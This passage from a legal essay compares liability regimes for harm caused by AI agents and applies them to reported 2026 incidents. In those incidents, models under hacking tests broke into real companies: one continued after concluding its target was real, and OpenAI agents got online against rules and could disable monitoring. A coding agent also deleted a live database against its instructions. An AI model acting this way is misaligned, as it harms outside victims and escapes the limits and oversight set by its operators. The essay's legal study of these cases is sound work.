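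Britain also avoided the question, by making the insurer pay first when an officially recognised automated car causes an accident while driving itself. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. The victim is paid quickly, and the insurer, which handles thousands of claims, takes on the difficult argument about software. But the manufacturer owes only what it would under ordinary law, so the scheme does more to help victims than to strengthen the manufacturer's incentive to prevent accidents. It also depends on compulsory car insurance, and no similar requirement applies to the bakery's agent.

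### Incentives or blame?

The florist's prospects vary widely under these measures.

| Measure | Model it implies | What the florist would gain | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho and Utah personhood laws | None (AI is not a person) | Nothing | In force |
| Ohio HB 469 | Tool | A claim against the bakery | Session ends 31 December |
| Kentucky proposal | Tool | Nothing | Announced, for the 2027 session |
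| Delaware draft | Company | A claim against the bakery's AIC, and perhaps more | Not introduced by 19 November |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Product | Nothing, because the flowers were business stock | Covers products marketed after 9 December |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Tool | Easier proof of carelessness, in some cases | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Product | Probably a claim against a careless developer | Congress ends 3 January 2027 |
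| New Jersey A5607 | Product | Nothing, because the florist was not a user | In committee in mid-November |
| Rhode Island S 358 | Employee of the developer | A claim against the developer | Did not pass in 2025 |
| California AB 316 | Tool | One fewer excuse to answer | In force |

Some sponsors do talk about incentives. The LEAD Act's full title begins "Aligning Incentives", and Capitol Releases quotes Durbin's prediction that lawsuits will "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind". In September 2026 several senators called for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that they believed this would give companies more incentive to stop attacks by rogue agents.

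Delaware's supporters had other priorities. In Delaware News, one state senator spoke of "putting Delaware ahead of other states", and a representative spoke of investing in the economy, the workforce and public trust. In Fortune (2026), advocates of the AIC argued that it would give victims "a defined target" for damages. That helps victims only if the target has money, and it makes agents safer only if losing the money would matter to someone who can change the agent.

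Sponsors' speeches are weak evidence of what a legislature weighed, and the texts of the proposals are better evidence. Lawmakers who had thought hard about incentives would ask who can fix the agent and whether that party has enough to lose. Three proposals address these questions, though none is law. The EU's expert group placed strict liability on whoever had more control, Rhode Island's bill makes the developer liable, and Delaware's draft addresses the questions in part through its capital rules.

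The American measures in the table that have become law are those that burden companies least. They declare that AI is not a person, or forbid companies to blame their AI, an excuse that courts were already inclined to reject. On this evidence, legislators have agreed much more readily on forbidding that excuse than on what companies should pay. Yet neither the bakery nor the developer needs to blame the AI to defeat the florist's claim. The bakery can point out that it had no warning, and the developer can point out that nobody has proved what better training would have achieved.

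The new Congress may change this. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Democrats are preparing bills on company liability for when they take control in January. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would instead impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, such a law could displace AB 316 and stop New Jersey from adopting strict liability. Victims would then have to rely on a federal duty of care, which rewards companies only for precautions a court knows to ask about, and on regulators to identify other precautions.

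## How would each comparison handle the AI break-ins of 2026?

The florist's case is invented, but similar things happened several times in 2026. During tests of their hacking skills, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other companies' computer systems. None of the four developers had intended this. Most of the known facts come from the developers, who are also the likely defendants.

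### What the developers reported

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Each model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the exercises. Neither company noticed for months. Anthropic found the break-ins in late July, when it searched 141,006 old test runs after a similar announcement by OpenAI. The two victims it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

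In the incident that did the most harm, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs, took login details and got into a database of live customer records. In every run it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, including one at a security firm. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

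In July Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It changed its mind in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, and described Anthropic's models as reckless and biased towards explaining away evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both habits in earlier system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, but its pre-release tests had not led it to expect anything this serious.

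OpenAI had clearer warnings. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of its agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting online against the rules. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security leaders handling the outage did not know the significance of what the team had seen, and hacking tests resumed after repairs. Within days, agents had broken into Hugging Face and taken login details and some private data. Above the Law reports that Hugging Face had already contacted law enforcement when OpenAI came forward.

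Irregular's exercises also led to break-ins by models from Google and Meta. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May and stopped once it identified them as real (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Irregular attributes Meta's incident to the "exact same" fault that Anthropic had disclosed (The Star, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*).

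### The wrong company with the right name

Suppose the company that Opus 4.7 attacked sues Anthropic. On the tool view, Anthropic itself broke in, using its own software in its own test, and there is no customer to share the blame. The suing company would still have to prove that Anthropic was careless. Product liability is a poor fit because Anthropic was testing models it had not yet released.

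Carelessness should be easier to prove here than in most AI cases. Anthropic's July report says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the test logs live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It adds that the models would probably have stayed offline if their instructions had listed the permitted targets.

Anthropic could reply that nobody foresaw the break-in. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that this defence will weaken as such incidents become more common. Anthropic could also blame Irregular, and the company that was broken into might sue both. A bigger obstacle to its claim may be American courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating an intrusion and warning customers. The model also deleted some records, which a court might or might not treat as property damage.

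### Hacking without a hacker

The company might prefer to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes hacking a crime and gives its victims a civil claim. A human who did what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face would probably have broken this law, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*. But the basic offence requires intentional access to a computer without permission, and Anthropic's staff intended their model to break into a fictional company, not a real one.

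Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest a way around this in *AI Gone Rogue*. They argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world could be reckless, and one part of the Act covers people who recklessly cause damage. But that offence also requires intentional access, and recklessness is enough only for the damage that follows.

Both cited precedents involve software that was meant to reach other people's machines, which limits how well they fit Anthropic's case. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeal court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court let a claim proceed over a remote software update that damaged a car's system. Morris and Porsche misjudged the consequences of their software, whereas Anthropic did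 not know that its model could reach anyone's computer at all.

In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit treated the customer as the one accessing Amazon's store. Opus 4.7 was not acting for a user when it accessed its target, so a court could more easily treat the access as Anthropic's own. The court would still have to find a person who intended the access.

Calling the model an employee would not supply that intention. A company can be guilty of a crime an employee commits on its behalf, but Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that this depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. Ayres and Balkin's presumption that an agent intends the foreseeable results of its acts might fill the gap in a civil claim, but criminal courts are much less willing to presume intent. English law may have a similar gap, since Mishcon de Reya asks whether it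 should be an offence to carelessly or recklessly release a system that could do this kind of harm.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for illegal hacking. The order cannot change what prosecutors must prove. When Cohen and colleagues wrote in August, no court had decided how to measure intent in a break-in by an AI system.

### Who has sued

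None of the companies that the models broke into appears to have sued. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said in August that he did not plan to sue, although he worried about agents whose creators are not accountable for them.

On 29 September, the public-interest law group LASST sued OpenAI in California, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST alleges that OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face hack that hundreds of agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). It wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

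Several state attorneys general formed a coalition in August to press OpenAI for answers, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Because this is a nuisance claim, Bonta does not have to show that anybody intended the break-in. But neither lawsuit is designed to compensate Hugging Face. Both are at an early stage, and nobody appears to have announced a settlement over any of the break-ins.

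Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude they should publish less, but Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so saying nothing carries a legal risk too.

### The same break-in under the other comparisons

If Opus 4.7 were an animal, Anthropic would clearly be its keeper. Under the rule for wild animals, the company that was broken into would only have to prove that the model caused the damage. Only this version of the animal comparison would reward Anthropic for better training as well as for better-sealed test machines. Anthropic found that additional alignment training made its models less likely to explain away inconvenient evidence, but a judge deciding what counts as reasonable care would be unlikely to know to require such training.

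Under the rule for ordinary animals, the company must also prove that Anthropic knew of the tendency. System cards might serve as notice, but the examples Anthropic gives from them concern other models in other situations. The company can argue more simply that Anthropic knew of the tendency because it had told the model to attack, just as someone who orders a dog to bite a dummy knows that the dog bites.

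The Animals Act would make it harder for OpenAI to deny knowledge. If the team that saw the agents getting online in May counts as being in charge of them, the Act would treat OpenAI as knowing what that team knew, even though the people who restarted the tests had not understood the danger.

The employee comparison depends on what a human tester in the model's place would owe. A tester who realised the target was a real company and continued would be liable, so Anthropic would have to pay for what Opus 4.7 did. Gemini and Anthropic's research model are harder cases because both stopped. A tester whose employer had said every target was fake might not have been careless until they had good reason to doubt it. The employer would then owe nothing for the tester's conduct up to that point, unless the court applied the law of trespass, which does not excuse honest mistakes. The employer could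 still be liable for its own carelessness in leaving the machines online.

This gives developers a perverse incentive to tell models more firmly that nothing is real, because doing so makes it easier to excuse what the models do. Yet Anthropic thinks its models might have behaved differently if their instructions had made clear that they had internet access.

A court should also be careful about relying on what a model writes about its own beliefs. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with the evidence edited to make the internet look more real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but continued to attack, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Huberman's standard, what a reasonable tester would have noticed, would be safer because it does not depend on the model's account of itself.

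If the model were a child, the result would depend on the country. Under the French rule, Anthropic would have to pay. Under the German rule, it would have to prove that it had supervised the model properly, which would be difficult after its admission about live monitoring. Under section 316, the company that was broken into would probably lose, because it faces the same obstacles as the florist. It suffered no bodily harm. Nobody at Anthropic knew of an imminent danger because nobody was watching the logs, so Anthropic would benefit from not watching.

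The company comparison would change the outcome only if Anthropic had set up a separate company to run its tests. The victim could then collect whatever that company held, but would have to prove Anthropic's own carelessness to get more. A developer that expected accidents during testing would have an obvious reason to set up such a company.

Apart from that arrangement, every comparison that gives the victim a claim makes Anthropic the defendant, and the comparisons differ only in what the victim must prove. In each case, the victim must also know whom to sue. At least two victims learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic had searched for them, and it later widened that search to about 481 million transcripts. A developer that never searched would probably have paid these victims nothing, even under strict liability.

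### When a customer runs the agent

PocketOS is a small business that makes booking software for car-rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Crane, describes an incident on 24 April 2026 involving the company's coding agent, which was made by Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task on a test copy of the software, the agent had a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting stored data. It used an access key from an unrelated file, and within nine seconds it had deleted PocketOS's live database and the backups stored with it. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive actions that nobody had requested. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

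Writing for Railway, which hosted the database, Abdelwahab confirms the main facts in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and adds that the company later recovered all the data. The two accounts differ about the access key. Crane complains that every Railway key gave full control, while Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed but Railway had not made the choice obvious.

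Crane also published a message in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. He calls it the agent's confession, and news outlets such as 6abc reported it. The message is some evidence of what the rules were, but weak evidence of why the agent ignored them. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 shows that a model's explanation of its own conduct can be misleading.

Suppose a rental firm lost $20,000 of business that weekend. It could sue PocketOS for breach of contract, subject to any limits in the contract. To succeed in tort, it would first have to persuade a court that deleting its booking data damaged its property. If the court saw only a financial loss, none of the comparisons would help much, because they help determine who is liable for a wrong, not which losses the law compensates. The table assumes that the court accepts the deletion as property damage.

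| Comparison | Who pays for the Opus 4.7 break-in | Who pays the rental firm | What Cursor and Anthropic gain by preventing such deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Anthropic, if careless | PocketOS, under its contract or if careless; a developer, if the firm can prove its carelessness or a defect | Little, unless the firm can prove a claim against them |
| Ordinary animal | Anthropic, if it knew of the tendency | Any keeper that knew of the tendency | Lower liability, if they are keepers and knew |
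| Wild animal | Anthropic | Every keeper | Lower liability, if they are keepers |
| Employee | Anthropic, if a human tester would be liable | PocketOS, or a developer that counts as the employer | Lower liability, if they are employers |
| Child, under section 316 | Probably nobody | Probably nobody | Almost nothing |
| Child, under the French rule | Anthropic | Cursor, Anthropic or both, as parents | Lower liability |
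| Company | The testing company, if there is one, up to its assets | The company that runs the agent, up to its assets | Higher prices from owners with money at stake |

PocketOS's own precautions matter much more under some comparisons than others. Crane stresses that he had paid for the most capable model and given it explicit safety rules. In a negligence claim, that is evidence of care, although leaving a powerful key where the agent could find it is evidence against him. If the agent were an employee, his rules would be no defence, because an engineer who deleted customers' records on a guess would be careless and would usually still be acting within the scope of employment.

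Under the rule for ordinary animals, the dispute would be about who knew the agent was dangerous. Crane cites a Cursor employee's public admission in December 2025 of a critical bug, after an agent had deleted files despite an order to stop. If Cursor counts as a keeper, it would therefore struggle to claim that it didn't know. PocketOS might owe nothing if it had not heard of such incidents, although an English court might treat it as knowing what users of coding agents generally know.

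If the law treated the agent as a child, its two possible parents would be Anthropic, which trained the model, and Cursor, which built it into a coding agent and decided what it could do without approval. A court could hold both liable, as French law does with separated parents. Under the German rule, PocketOS could also be liable as the party that had taken over supervision, unless it proved that it had supervised the agent properly.

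PocketOS is a small business, so the rental firms might not collect their money even if the agent had no separate company. If 100 firms each lost $20,000, PocketOS would owe $2 million. Limited liability is easier to defend here than in the break-in, since the rental firms chose to deal with PocketOS.

The comparisons also leave out Railway, which was not the agent's keeper, employer or parent, so only its contract or an ordinary negligence claim could have made it pay. Crane argues that written instructions cannot be the only safeguard and that the systems an agent connects to must enforce limits. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the route the agent used did not. Public embarrassment seems to have been enough to make Railway extend the delay to that route within days.

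Irregular was in a similar position in the break-ins, because fixing its exercises once would have protected outsiders from several developers' models. It might count as a keeper or supervisor if it had charge of the models during the tests, but a victim who looked only at who had trained the model could easily overlook Irregular.

PocketOS knew much less about its agent than the developers did, but some deployers are experts. On 28 July, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, detected that some agents in its tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* says that it had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Anthropic has said that the tests involved its model Mythos 5. A rule that held only the developer liable, as a parent, would make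 Anthropic liable for the whole incident. Anthropic could have trained a less reckless model, but AISI ran the tests and chose to connect the model to the internet.
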